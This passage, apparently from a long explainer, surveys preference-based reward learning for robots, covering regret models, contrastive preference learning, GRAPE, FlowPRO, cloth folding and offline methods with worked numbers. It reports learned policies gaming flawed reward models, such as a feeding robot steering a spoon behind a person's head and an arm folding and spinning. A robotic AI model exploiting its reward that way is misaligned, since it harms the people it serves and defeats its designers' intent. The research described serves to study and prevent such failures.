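Results from a grid may not hold for a robot arm. The regret reading assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when the judge lacks expertise. Although most people can tell which way the shelf is, few know the best way to move an arm's seven joints around a kettle.

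If people judge by regret, it is surprising that the summed-reward method worked so well on simulated robots. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suggest that the network meant to learn rewards learns an approximation of the advantages instead. For the mug robot, the network would give about 0 to a step towards the shelf and −2 to a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both. A policy trained on exact advantages still learns the best behaviour, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and any worse action scores less.

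If errors in the approximation lead the network to give some actions slightly more than 0, a loop of movements that returns the robot to where it started may have a positive total score. The robot could then score higher by repeating the loop forever than by finishing the task. Knox and colleagues found that the harm to the robot's behavior depends on how high such loops can score.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge clips rather than change the algorithm. When the screen displayed each clip's regret or summed reward, people's choices agreed with that number more often, even though nobody had told them to use it. A real system couldn't display these numbers, because it doesn't know the reward. Teaching people to work out either quantity themselves also changed their choices. Lessons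 in summed reward still had an effect when people judged clips from a different game, but lessons in regret had no measurable effect there, possibly because the lessons were tiring. Rewording the question helped only for some interpretations of preference in some settings.

### Training a policy on regret

Regret is hard to use because V* depends on the best possible behaviour under a reward that the algorithm is still learning. Each time the estimated reward changes, the algorithm must recompute that behaviour. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removed both the reward and V* from the calculation.

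Their derivation starts from the regret reading. Since regret is the negative of the summed advantages, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ_A γ^t adv(s_t, a_t) − Σ_B γ^t adv(s_t, a_t) )

Here adv is the advantage, each sum runs over the steps of one clip, and γ is the discount factor.

The next step uses maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. If α sets the size of the bonus, a known result links the best policy π* to the advantages:

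π*(a|s) = exp(adv(s, a) / α), and therefore adv(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

For example, if α is 1 and the best policy chooses among three wrist movements with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, their advantages are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Even the most likely movement has an advantage slightly below zero, because always choosing it would give up the bonus for variety.

This means the log-probability of an action can stand in for its advantage. Putting the policy in training, π, into the first formula gives a prediction of human choices that contains nothing else to learn:

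P(A preferred to B) = σ( α Σ_A γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) − α Σ_B γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) )

The loss is again the negative log of the predicted probability of the person's choice. Suppose the clips are three steps long, α and γ are 1, and the policy gives every action in both clips the same probability. The predicted probability is then 50%. If training makes each action in the preferred clip twice as likely as each action in the rejected one, it rises to 89%. DPO makes a similar substitution for whole answers, while contrastive preference learning adds up log-probabilities over a sequence of actions.

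Like DPO, the method trains without a reward model, reinforcement learning or new rollouts. Hejna and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy if people judge by regret and supply unlimited comparisons.

Many policies fit a limited number of comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Suppose a preferred action has a log-probability of −1 and a rejected one −2. If both fall by 1, the gap stays the same and so does the loss. But the probability left for all other actions rises from 50% to 81%, and on a robot those could be movements that appear nowhere in the data.

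Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the same change lowers the predicted probability of the person's choice from 50% to 38%, which raises the loss. They also begin with supervised fine-tuning on the recorded clips, so the policy starts close to the data.

The researchers tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into 64-step clips. The main competing method first learned a reward from the comparisons, then applied reinforcement learning to the same recordings. When every pair among 2,500 clips had a label and the policy received exact positions rather than images, contrastive preference learning averaged a 67% success rate, compared with 56% for the competing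 method and 51% for imitation of the preferred clips. With images and only one comparison for every two clips, both preference methods succeeded about 65% of the time. Training on images took 10.2 hours with contrastive preference learning and 16.5 with the competing method, which used more than four times as many parameters.

In these tests, an expert policy that had already mastered each task, rather than people, supplied the labels by estimating regret. The experiments therefore show that the method works when the judges behave as its theory assumes. The method also requires a value for γ, which Hejna and colleagues say would be difficult to communicate to a human judge. Long clips use a lot of memory.

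### Different rewards behind the same choices

Even a perfectly consistent judge's choices can leave the reward uncertain. Under the summed-reward reading, adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted choice between clips of equal length. If the mug robot received +1 per step instead of −1, the rewards in clips A and B would each sum to 3, and the predicted chance of choosing either clip would still be one half.

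But the best behaviour would change completely. With a reward of −1 per step, the robot should place the mug quickly, and with +1 per step it should never place it, because finishing stops the reward. Knox and colleagues say this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments. Developers can avoid it by making every run the same length, but many household tasks end when the job is done. Contrastive preference learning avoids it because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so training can't raise the log-probability of every action by the same amount.

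Comparisons can also fail to show how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −10. The gamble is better than the safe action on average if winning is worth 11, but worse if winning is worth 9. Someone who compares the outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases.

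A robot might gamble by tossing a mug onto the shelf to save time. If a person never prefers a motion that breaks the mug, their answers show that breakage is bad, but not how bad. Inconsistent answers would reveal more, because the Bradley–Terry formula estimates how much worse one option is from how often people choose it. This is a drawback for safety, since people's answers should vary least on the worst accidents.

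Regret avoids both problems in theory. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare every possible pair of clips by regret, with no limit on the number of comparisons, their answers identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. In the gamble, people would have to approve of a worthwhile toss even after watching the mug break. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

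### Features that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also predict people's choices correctly by relying on a feature that just happens to accompany the preferred behaviour in its data. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a related example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and a player trained by reinforcement learning can learn to run right instead of learning to reach the coin.

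Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem on three simulated tasks. For each task, they used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and trained a policy on the model's scores. They also trained a policy on the known reward as a baseline.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
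| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked, in that it found behavior that the reward model scored highly. On all three tasks, the model gave the failing policy higher scores than the good one.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned that lower values are better on a scale that is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it, though it could have learned that a shorter distance to the mouth is better. It correctly ranks a spoon 2 centimetres in front of the mouth above one 10 centimetres in front, but it ranks a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth above both. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

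The accuracy test didn't reveal this error because its pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training data. As in Pong, the error mattered only once the policy left the situations the data covered, which on a real robot would happen next to a person. High accuracy on unseen comparisons is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is safe to train on, and Tien and colleagues found that higher accuracy sometimes came with worse behaviour.

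Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the model's inputs included joint angles and speeds that had no bearing on the reward, and the policy learned to fold its arm and spin. Performance improved almost steadily as the team removed these inputs. Irrelevant information is much harder to remove from a camera image than from a list of joint angles.

Tien and colleagues recommend collecting data from more situations and asking people further questions as learning proceeds. Both can require new behaviour for people to judge, and producing it on a physical robot brings back the risk of trial and error.

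### Asking for reasons

Asking people why they chose a clip provides more information without another trial. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the choices don't reveal whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that size does.

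Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, or vector, called φ. A pretrained language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the task description into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. The trajectory's score is the product φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

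One part of the loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula only to the part of the score based on the person's reason, so that part has to account for the choice. Another penalises any difference between the two trajectories' remaining scores. In a simplified example where the reason is size, the large red box scores 2 for size and 5 for redness, and the small blue box scores 1 and 0. An ordinary reward model can account for the choice mostly by redness. ReCouPLe must account for it by the difference of 1 in size, and the difference of 5 in redness adds a penalty of 5², or 25, which falls as training reduces that difference. A further term stops the part based on the reason from making up the whole score.

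Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The team then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the correct trajectory. The table gives the results for picking up the cube, with reward models trained on two or four tasks together. The middle row shows a method that uses the reasons as an extra training signal but doesn't split the score.

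| Training data | Object data, 2 tasks | Object data, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices only | 60% | 71% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons as an extra signal | 62% | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe | 82% | 77% | 71% | 96% |

The 17% is far below chance because the model was following colour, which now indicated the wrong cube. Training on more tasks helped most of the image-based models even without ReCouPLe, since the colours differed between tasks. ReCouPLe wasn't always best. On the cube-pulling task, with object data and training on four tasks, it scored 86%, compared with 91% for choices alone.

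People may not need to explain every choice. ReCouPLe scored 78% on picking up the cube from object data in the two-task setting when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. It scored 87% with different wordings of the reason. The benefit was smaller on a new task for which the model had been given no comparisons. Accuracy there rose from 55% to 66%.

Programs generated both the choices and the reasons, and all the tests took place in simulation. In the cube tasks, every reason correctly named the one feature that mattered. Real people may have several reasons for a choice, and penalising every difference outside the stated one can make the model ignore something else they care about. Hwang and colleagues offer a looser version of the penalty for such cases. It did better in tests with irrelevant background colours and a wider range of reasons. Their method still needs a separate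 round of reinforcement learning to produce a policy, and it assumes the reasons are reliable. If someone gives the wrong reason, the training may teach the model to ignore the feature that guided their choice.

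## Training a robot policy directly on comparisons

DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning, but its loss requires the probability the policy gives each answer. These probabilities are easy to compute for a chatbot but harder for a robot, because each attempt consists of hundreds of actions and the room changes in response to each one. Many current robot policies also don't output action probabilities.

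### Comparing whole runs

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, adapted DPO to vision-language-action models by treating a whole trajectory as the answer. (SafeVLA came from a different team, although its first author is also called Zhang.) They start from the usual RLHF objective. For a trajectory ζ, the best policy again ties the reward to a ratio of probabilities:

r(ζ) = β log(π(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)) + β log Z

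Z depends on the instruction and the robot's starting situation. As in DPO, it cancels only between trajectories that share both.

The next step is to find the probability of a trajectory. This is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the room's responses to them. The responses don't depend on which policy is running, so they cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

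log(π(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)) = Σ log(π(a_t|o_t) / π_ref(a_t|o_t))

Here o_t is the observation at step t and a_t is the action. With ζ_w as the preferred trajectory and ζ_l as the rejected one, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β Σ_w log(π(a_t|o_t) / π_ref(a_t|o_t)) − β Σ_l log(π(a_t|o_t) / π_ref(a_t|o_t)) )

Zhang and colleagues call this trajectory-wise preference optimisation. The derivation is exact only if the same actions always have the same outcome. If a mug can slip by chance, for example, the loss also rewards or penalises the policy for luck.

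To test the method on a real robot arm, the team fine-tuned OpenVLA on 320 demonstrations. The fine-tuned policy then attempted 15 tasks five times each, and the team selected 30 of the 75 trajectories as preference data. A program, rather than a person, ranked the trajectories by task success, the probability the policy assigned to them, and cost functions from a language model.

The evaluation covered 300 trials, ten on each of 30 tasks. Most tasks differed from the training data in their objects, background, wording or type of action. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of trials, compared with 39.3% for DPO applied to individual steps and 32.3% for imitation alone. On the four tasks closest to the training data, GRAPE succeeded in 27 of 40 trials and step-wise DPO in 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

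The paper reports gains of 51.79% on familiar tasks and 58.20% on unfamiliar ones, both relative to the imitation policy's success rate. A rise in success rate from 32.3% to 50.3% is 18 percentage points, or a 56% relative gain, and the robot still fails about half the time.

The ranking also determines what the robot learns to prioritize. When the team ranked runs with more weight on avoiding collisions, the real arm's collision rate fell from 53% to 30%. When they ranked for speed, it rose to 58%.

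### Pairs that start alike

*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that preference pairs are hard to collect on robots because interactions are irreversible, which makes it difficult to record both a good and a bad action for the same observation. A chatbot can answer the same prompt repeatedly, but once a robot arm has knocked over a mug, someone has to put every object back before anyone can show what the arm should have done. The paper's method therefore uses an objective that doesn't require pairs.

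Even runs that start alike soon diverge. Two seconds in, the gripper may be above the mug in one run and beside it in the other. The two actions at that moment respond to different situations, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which is better. This may partly explain why step-wise DPO did worse in GRAPE's tests, a result Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in the step-level preferences.

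But adding up whole runs can make the loss small before the probability of any single action has changed much. Suppose two runs last 200 steps each and β is 1. If training makes every action in the preferred run 1% more likely and every action in the rejected run 1% less likely, the sums are about +2 and −2, so the predicted probability of the correct choice is σ(4), or 98%. Training then has little error left to correct, even though the loose grip that dropped the mug is only 1% less likely than before.

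A third option is to build pairs from recordings. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) draw lines on a camera image to show how points in the scene are about to move, and the policy has to output the action that produces that motion. The recorded action is preferred, and the rejected action comes from a different image in the same training batch, so no robot has to move. The full procedure, which ends with more supervised fine-tuning, raised OpenVLA's average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks by 3.15%. A randomly chosen action is usually obviously wrong, so these pairs can teach a policy to use the camera image but contain little information about human preferences, such as whether people like a mug set down softly.

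### Policies that give no probabilities

OpenVLA represents each action as seven tokens and assigns each token a probability. Chen and colleagues multiply these to get the probability of the whole action, which DPO needs. If each token has a probability of 80%, the action has a probability of 0.8^7, or 21%.

Many newer policies use flow matching instead, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robotics as the largest application area for such policies. Flow matching policies are meant to produce actions faster than diffusion policies. The part of the network called the action head refines random numbers into a chunk of actions. At every step, it predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the numbers should change.

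During training, the algorithm takes a demonstrated chunk a, draws random noise ε and picks a time t between 0 and 1. It mixes the two and measures how far the network's predicted velocity v is from the correct one:

x_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · a

error = ‖v(x_t, t, s) − (a − ε)‖²

The letter s stands for what the robot observes and the instruction. Suppose the action is a single number, a wrist movement of 4 millimetres, and the noise is 1. Halfway from the noise to the action, the mixture is 2.5, and the correct velocity is 4 − 1 = 3. If the network predicts 2, the error is 1.

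When the robot is working, it has no demonstrated action to aim at, so the action head draws a random starting point and follows the network's predictions. The robot system described in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, does this in ten steps. If the starting point is 1 and the predicted velocity is always 3, each step adds 0.3 and the result is 4. This example uses a single number, but a chunk in FlowPRO, the project in which an operator rewinds a failing robot, contains 1,000 numbers, which describe one second of motion for two arms.

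Nothing in this procedure states how probable the finished chunk was. It is possible to calculate the probability from the velocities, but doing so for every action in every training update would be very expensive. Wu and colleagues, who developed FlowPRO, use the regression error in its place. An action's score is:

r(s, a) = (β/2) · (error under the reference policy − error under the policy in training)

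Both errors are averages over many draws of noise and time. If training reduces the average error on an action from 0.8 to 0.6, and β is 3.5 as in FlowPRO, the action scores 0.35. This score replaces β times the log-ratio in the DPO loss. Researchers had already used the same substitution to train image and video generators. The substitution is approximate, because a lower error usually but not always means a higher probability.

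### How DPO can make good actions less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two scores. If β is 1 and the preferred and rejected actions have log-ratios of +1 and −1, the gap is 2 and the loss is 0.13. Log-ratios of −1 and −3 would give the same gap and the same loss.

The two policies would behave very differently. The first makes the preferred action 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The second reduces the preferred action to 37% of its original probability and the rejected action to 5%. The lost probability goes to other actions, which nobody has judged. This can also happen in contrastive preference learning.

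Flow matching makes the second outcome easier to reach. An error can't go below zero, so the preferred action's score can rise only so far. If the reference policy's error is 0.8 and β is 3.5, the score can never exceed 1.4. But the error on the rejected action has no upper limit, so the gap can keep growing. The two actions also usually start from the same place and look similar, so a network that gets much worse at producing one will probably get worse at producing the other.

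When Wu and colleagues trained a robot policy with plain DPO, the preferred actions' scores fell to around −100 but stayed above the rejected actions' scores. With β at 3.5, a score of −100 means the squared error on the preferred actions had risen by about 57. The loss improved while the policy's motions drifted away from both the preferred and the rejected examples. Wu and colleagues call this reward hacking, although DPO has no separate reward model.

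### Rewinding a failure

FlowPRO addresses both the matching problem and the falling-likelihood problem. After stopping a failing run, the operator chooses how far to rewind it, usually to just before the mistake began, then resets the scene to that point and demonstrates the correct motion. The robot's motion between that point and the stop becomes the rejected trajectory, and the operator's correction becomes the preferred one. Both start from the same situation, apart from small errors in repositioning the objects.

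Rollback works only while the failure is reversible. It can't restore a broken mug, so the operator has to intervene before the damage happens. Resetting the scene also takes effort. In a survey of the project's own operators, only about 56% agreed that resetting was quick and easy, although most rated the system highly in other respects.

The two trajectories still separate after their shared start. At a point where the robot has drifted to the left of the shelf, there is a record of what it did next but not of what it should have done. Wu and colleagues fill the gap with a synthetic action:

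1. Pick a point on the failing trajectory and find the nearest point on the correction, judged by the gripper's position, angle and opening.
2. Draw a smooth curve that joins the correction a little further along. The curve takes up the first 0.7 seconds of the one-second chunk.
3. Follow the correction for the remaining 0.3 seconds.
4. Mark this chunk as preferred and the robot's real next second as rejected.

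Repeating this along the failing trajectory turns one intervention into many pairs, each with a good and a bad action for the same state. Nobody has performed or judged the synthetic actions, and one could in principle send the robot into an obstacle. To reduce that danger, the procedure starts no curves in the last second before the stop, when the gripper may be about to hit something. The team reports no failures it could trace to a synthetic action.

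States on the correction, by contrast, have no bad action to compare against, because the robot did nothing wrong there. For these states and the original demonstrations, the method uses the good action for both places in the pair. The gap is then always zero, so the comparison has no effect and the rest of the loss trains the policy to imitate the action.

The remedy for falling likelihood is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that discourages extreme scores. It comes from a method called proximalized preference optimization, which other researchers developed for language models. For an action with score r, the term is:

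R(r) = −½ log σ(r) − ½ log σ(−r)

R is smallest when r is 0 and grows as r moves in either direction. The preference part of the loss becomes:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + R(r_w) + R(r_l)

With this change, training no longer treats the two cases above as equally good. Scores of +1 and −1 now give a total loss of 1.75, while −1 and −3 give 2.49. The change also stops the gap between the two scores from growing without limit. If nothing else affected the scores, the loss would be lowest at about +0.76 and −0.76.

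The regulariser keeps the policy from collapsing but does little to move it towards the good action. Wu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary imitation loss on preferred actions, with three times the weight of the preference loss. They repeat the process for three rounds. In each round, the latest policy runs on the robot, the operator collects new corrections, and the previous round's policy becomes the reference. In the first round, 80% of each training batch comes from the new corrections and 20% from the original demonstrations. Later rounds also replay old corrections so that the robot doesn't repeat earlier mistakes.

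### What the rejected motions add

The team tested each part of the loss after one round of training, using a task where two robot arms pack cosmetics containers into a holder. The containers started either in areas that the demonstrations covered (familiar starts) or elsewhere (unfamiliar starts).

| Training loss | Familiar starts | Unfamiliar starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |
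| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and regulariser | 88% | 81% |
| Full method | 94% | 91% |

Plain DPO ruined a policy that could already do much of the task. Adding imitation fixed this, but the combination did no better than imitation alone, so the rejected motions were useless or slightly harmful without the regulariser. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the full method's 4-point lead over imitation on familiar starts could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 16-point lead on unfamiliar starts. Learning what to avoid seems to help most where the robot has no demonstration to follow.

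Wu and colleagues then compared the full method with four others after three rounds:

- DAgger adds the operator's corrections to the demonstrations and retrains by imitation.
- Buffered DAgger does the same, but shows the policy the corrections as often as FlowPRO does.
- PI0.6* labels each action as good or bad during training, then asks the policy for good ones.
- The trajectory-wise method adds up scores over whole runs, as GRAPE does.

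The table gives success rates for policies that started from π0.5, a flow-matching VLA from Physical Intelligence. Each figure is the average over three training runs, with 100 trials per run.

| Method | Containers | Pen cap | USB plug | Pencil case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAgger | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Buffered DAgger | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| PI0.6* | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Trajectory-wise | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
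| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

FlowPRO also came first on all four tasks when training started from the older π0, and its lead over the best alternative ranged from 2 to 5 points across the eight comparisons. The comparison with buffered DAgger is the most informative, because that method trains on the same corrections just as often and differs only in ignoring the failures. FlowPRO beat it by 4 to 9 points. So the rejected motions helped, but imitating well-chosen corrections alone brought success to around 90%.

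The team ran all the alternatives itself and adapted two of them to its own data. Its version of PI0.6* leaves out the original's learned estimate of how well a run is going. Its trajectory-wise method replaces GRAPE's DPO loss with FlowPRO's loss, summing the scores over each run. These choices make it easier to see what each idea contributes, but the results don't show that FlowPRO beats the original systems. All the tests used one model of two-armed robot.

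In GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues found that comparing whole runs worked better than comparing steps, but in FlowPRO, Wu and colleagues found the reverse, by 3 to 7 points. The apparent contradiction probably comes from the quality of the step-level pairs. FlowPRO builds a good action for the exact state in which the robot made a bad one, so each step-level comparison is between two actions in the same state.

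Tencent has since made FlowPRO the final training stage of its robot system. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* claims that this stage brings success rates close to the maximum. Tencent's robotics laboratory helped develop FlowPRO, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Folding clothes in a preferred style

Each of FlowPRO's pairs contrasts a success with a failure. People may also prefer one competent way of doing a job to another. Moletta, Welle and Kragic studied such preferences in cloth folding in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026). Their robots learned three ways to fold each of three garments. For each target style, the team supplied 60 demonstrations of that style as preferred and 60 of a second style as rejected. The reference policy had already learned a third style from 100 demonstrations.

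They used diffusion policies, which give no simple probability either, so the loss uses the error in predicting the noise in an action, much as FlowPRO uses the error in predicting velocity. The team compared imitation of the preferred style with four preference methods:

- DPO contrasts one preferred demonstration with one rejected one.
- RPO contrasts each preferred demonstration with every rejected one in the batch and gives more weight to those with similar camera images.
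- KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each demonstration, with no pairs.
- RKO, the team's own method, adds RPO's weighting by similarity to KTO.

The robots attempted each task ten times with each policy and earned partial credit for each correct pick and place. A perfect fold scored 1. Across the nine tasks, imitation averaged 0.56, DPO 0.55, RPO 0.61, KTO 0.66 and RKO 0.69.

Plain DPO didn't collapse as it had in FlowPRO's test, but it scored below imitation on four of the nine tasks. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why it did less damage here. RKO beat imitation on all nine. Scores varied so much between attempts that an average over ten is typically accurate only to within about 0.2, so the result for any single task is weak evidence. Over all nine tasks, RKO's lead over imitation is probably real, but its lead over KTO could easily be chance. When Moletta and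 colleagues counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success, they estimated an 87% probability that RKO was better than imitation on trousers and 70% on sleeves.

Imitation used only the 60 preferred demonstrations and some practice on a separate folding task, while the preference methods also had the rejected demonstrations and the reference policy. This is an advantage in a household that already has recordings of several folding styles, because the robot can learn from the unwanted styles too. But these extra inputs make it harder to tell how much of the gain came from the loss itself. With only 20 preferred demonstrations of one trouser fold, RKO did worst of all the methods.

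The two methods that did best don't need pairs. This is encouraging, because labelling separate runs as good or bad avoids having to restore a scene. But the evidence is thin, since the labels in these tests came from the folding style and were always clear.

### How much of the chatbot method carries over

The core of the DPO loss works on robots. It is a logistic function of the gap between two scores, each measured against a reference policy. Supervised fine-tuning still has to come first, and in FlowPRO it also has to continue throughout preference training because the comparisons alone don't keep the policy close enough to good motions. Flow-matching and diffusion policies don't provide the exact probabilities that justify DPO's formula. The substitute used for these probabilities works well enough in practice, but the proof that DPO and RLHF share an ideal solution no longer strictly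 applies.

Some researchers avoid the pairwise loss. *OVOGO* (2026) trains a separate network on recorded robot experience to evaluate new actions from the policy, which reintroduces something close to a reward model. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses human interventions to guide a flow-matching policy while it runs.

These methods change the person's role more than they change the mathematics. None of the robots learned from someone who watched two runs and chose the better one. A program ranked GRAPE's runs, and the cloth-folding labels came from which style a demonstrator had used. FlowPRO's operators had to steer two arms precisely enough to insert a USB plug. Comparisons can let people judge motions they couldn't perform themselves, but FlowPRO gives up that advantage to get matched pairs.

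FlowPRO also gives up part of DPO's advantage, which is that the robot doesn't have to move during training. Wu and colleagues describe FlowPRO as offline because each round of training uses a fixed set of data, but between rounds the newest policy runs on the real robot until it starts to fail. Each task needed 90 to 161 pairs, and every pair began with a robot going wrong while an operator watched for the moment to stop it. That is acceptable when the robot is handling pens and plastic containers, but not when it is handling a full kettle with a child in the room.

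## Learning only from recorded behaviour

The simplest way to avoid trial risk is to run no new trials. Demonstrations, test runs and practice on other tasks already produce plenty of recordings. In offline preference learning, a person compares segments from a fixed set of recordings, and an algorithm trains a policy on those comparisons and recordings alone. Unlike in FlowPRO, the robot doesn't move again until training is over. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) points out that the person only needs to see replays of what the robot has already done.

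### Where the risk goes

In offline training, no half-trained policy controls the arm, but making the recordings may still have been dangerous. A preference learner needs bad examples as well as good ones, and some robot had to produce them. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a policy on a fixed set of rollouts that the policy itself produced earlier, including poor ones. They worked in simulation, but on a physical arm each of those poor rollouts would have been a risky trial.

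Offline training doesn't make the finished policy safe either. Nobody sees how the policy behaves until it first runs in the kitchen, so it still needs its own clean trials.

### Guesses that no trial corrects

Suppose the recordings show a robot carrying mugs at 10 to 30 centimetres per second, and the owner always prefers the faster of two clips. Training can then go wrong in three steps:

1. The reward model learns that faster is better. This fits every recorded speed, but the model has no evidence about 100 centimetres per second. It extends the pattern and gives that speed the highest score of all.
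2. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest score, so the policy learns to carry mugs at 100 centimetres per second.
3. If the robot practised, the mug would fly off, the owner would reject the clip, and the reward model would learn from the mistake. Offline, nothing contradicts the guess.

Even random errors do harm, because the search favours the ones that are too high. Reinforcement learning often estimates the value of an action from its reward and the value of the best action available afterwards:

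Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 1, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the formula uses the highest of the ten estimates, which will typically be about 2.5. This inflated value raises the estimate for the action before it, and so on back through the run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same problem with neural networks, which can give high values to inputs unlike their data without receiving any signal to correct them.

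A reward model is less accurate when it learns from few comparisons. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared learned rewards with true ones on two simulated walking tasks. The learned rewards clustered near the middle of the scale, and policies that relied on them did much worse than policies given the true reward.

### Staying close and expecting the worst

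One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The penalty for drifting from the reference policy does this if the reference policy imitates that behaviour. The penalty for choosing a speed that nobody recorded then outweighs the high score that speed receives. But the penalty also makes it harder for the robot to drop bad habits that are common in the recordings.

Pessimism allows more freedom where the evidence is good. It subtracts a penalty Γ, which grows with uncertainty, from each estimated value:

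Q_pessimistic(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

Suppose the penalty is 1/√n for an action with n recordings. The robot has 400 recordings of placing a mug slowly, with an average score of 0.8, and four of placing it quickly, with an average of 1.0. Subtracting the penalty gives pessimistic values of 0.75 and 0.5, so the robot places the mug slowly. A robot that could practise would often add the same amount instead, which gives 0.85 and 1.5. It would then try the quick placement and find out how good it was.

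*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such optimism backfires offline because the robot can't collect the data that would correct it. The survey also notes that pessimism makes the policy avoid poorly recorded behaviour even where its true value may be high. If the quick placement is better, the offline robot will never discover that.

Counting recordings doesn't work with camera images, because no two are identical. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several value networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Where the networks disagree most, the algorithm lowers the discount factor, so that it relies less on doubtful predictions about the future. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with a factor of 0.99, but 3% with a factor of 0.7.

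Comparisons also leave the reward itself uncertain. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward model that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best one does. Calling this set R, they choose the policy π that maximises:

min over r in R of ( E_π[r(τ)] − E_ref[r(τ)] )

The first term is the policy's average score, and the second is the average score of a reference set of trajectories, such as the recorded ones. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between scores.

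In the mug example, two reward models might fit the owner's choices equally well. Both give slow carrying a score of 1 and moderate carrying a score of 2, but one gives very fast carrying a 5 and the other a −4. If half the recordings are slow and half moderate, the reference average is 1.5. In the worst case, moderate carrying beats this average by 0.5 and very fast carrying falls short of it by 5.5, so the robot chooses the moderate speed. Zhan and colleagues say the exact calculation is hard for a computer in general and suggest an approximation.

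### What the recordings have to cover

The support of a dataset is the set of behaviours it contains. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, their method can do nearly as well as any policy that the recordings cover. A common measure of coverage is:

C = the largest value of d_target(s, a) / d_recorded(s, a)

Here d is the fraction of runs in which a policy is in situation s and takes action a at a given step, and the maximum is over all situations, actions and steps. If a good policy grips the mug by its handle in half of its runs and the recorded robot did so in 1%, C is at least 50. If the recorded robot never did so, C is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

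In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that the number of trajectories their method needs grows in proportion to C when the goal is a sum of rewards for each step. The recordings must then cover the individual steps of a good run, but no single recording has to show the whole run. For example, some might show the robot picking up a mug, and others placing one from the same position.

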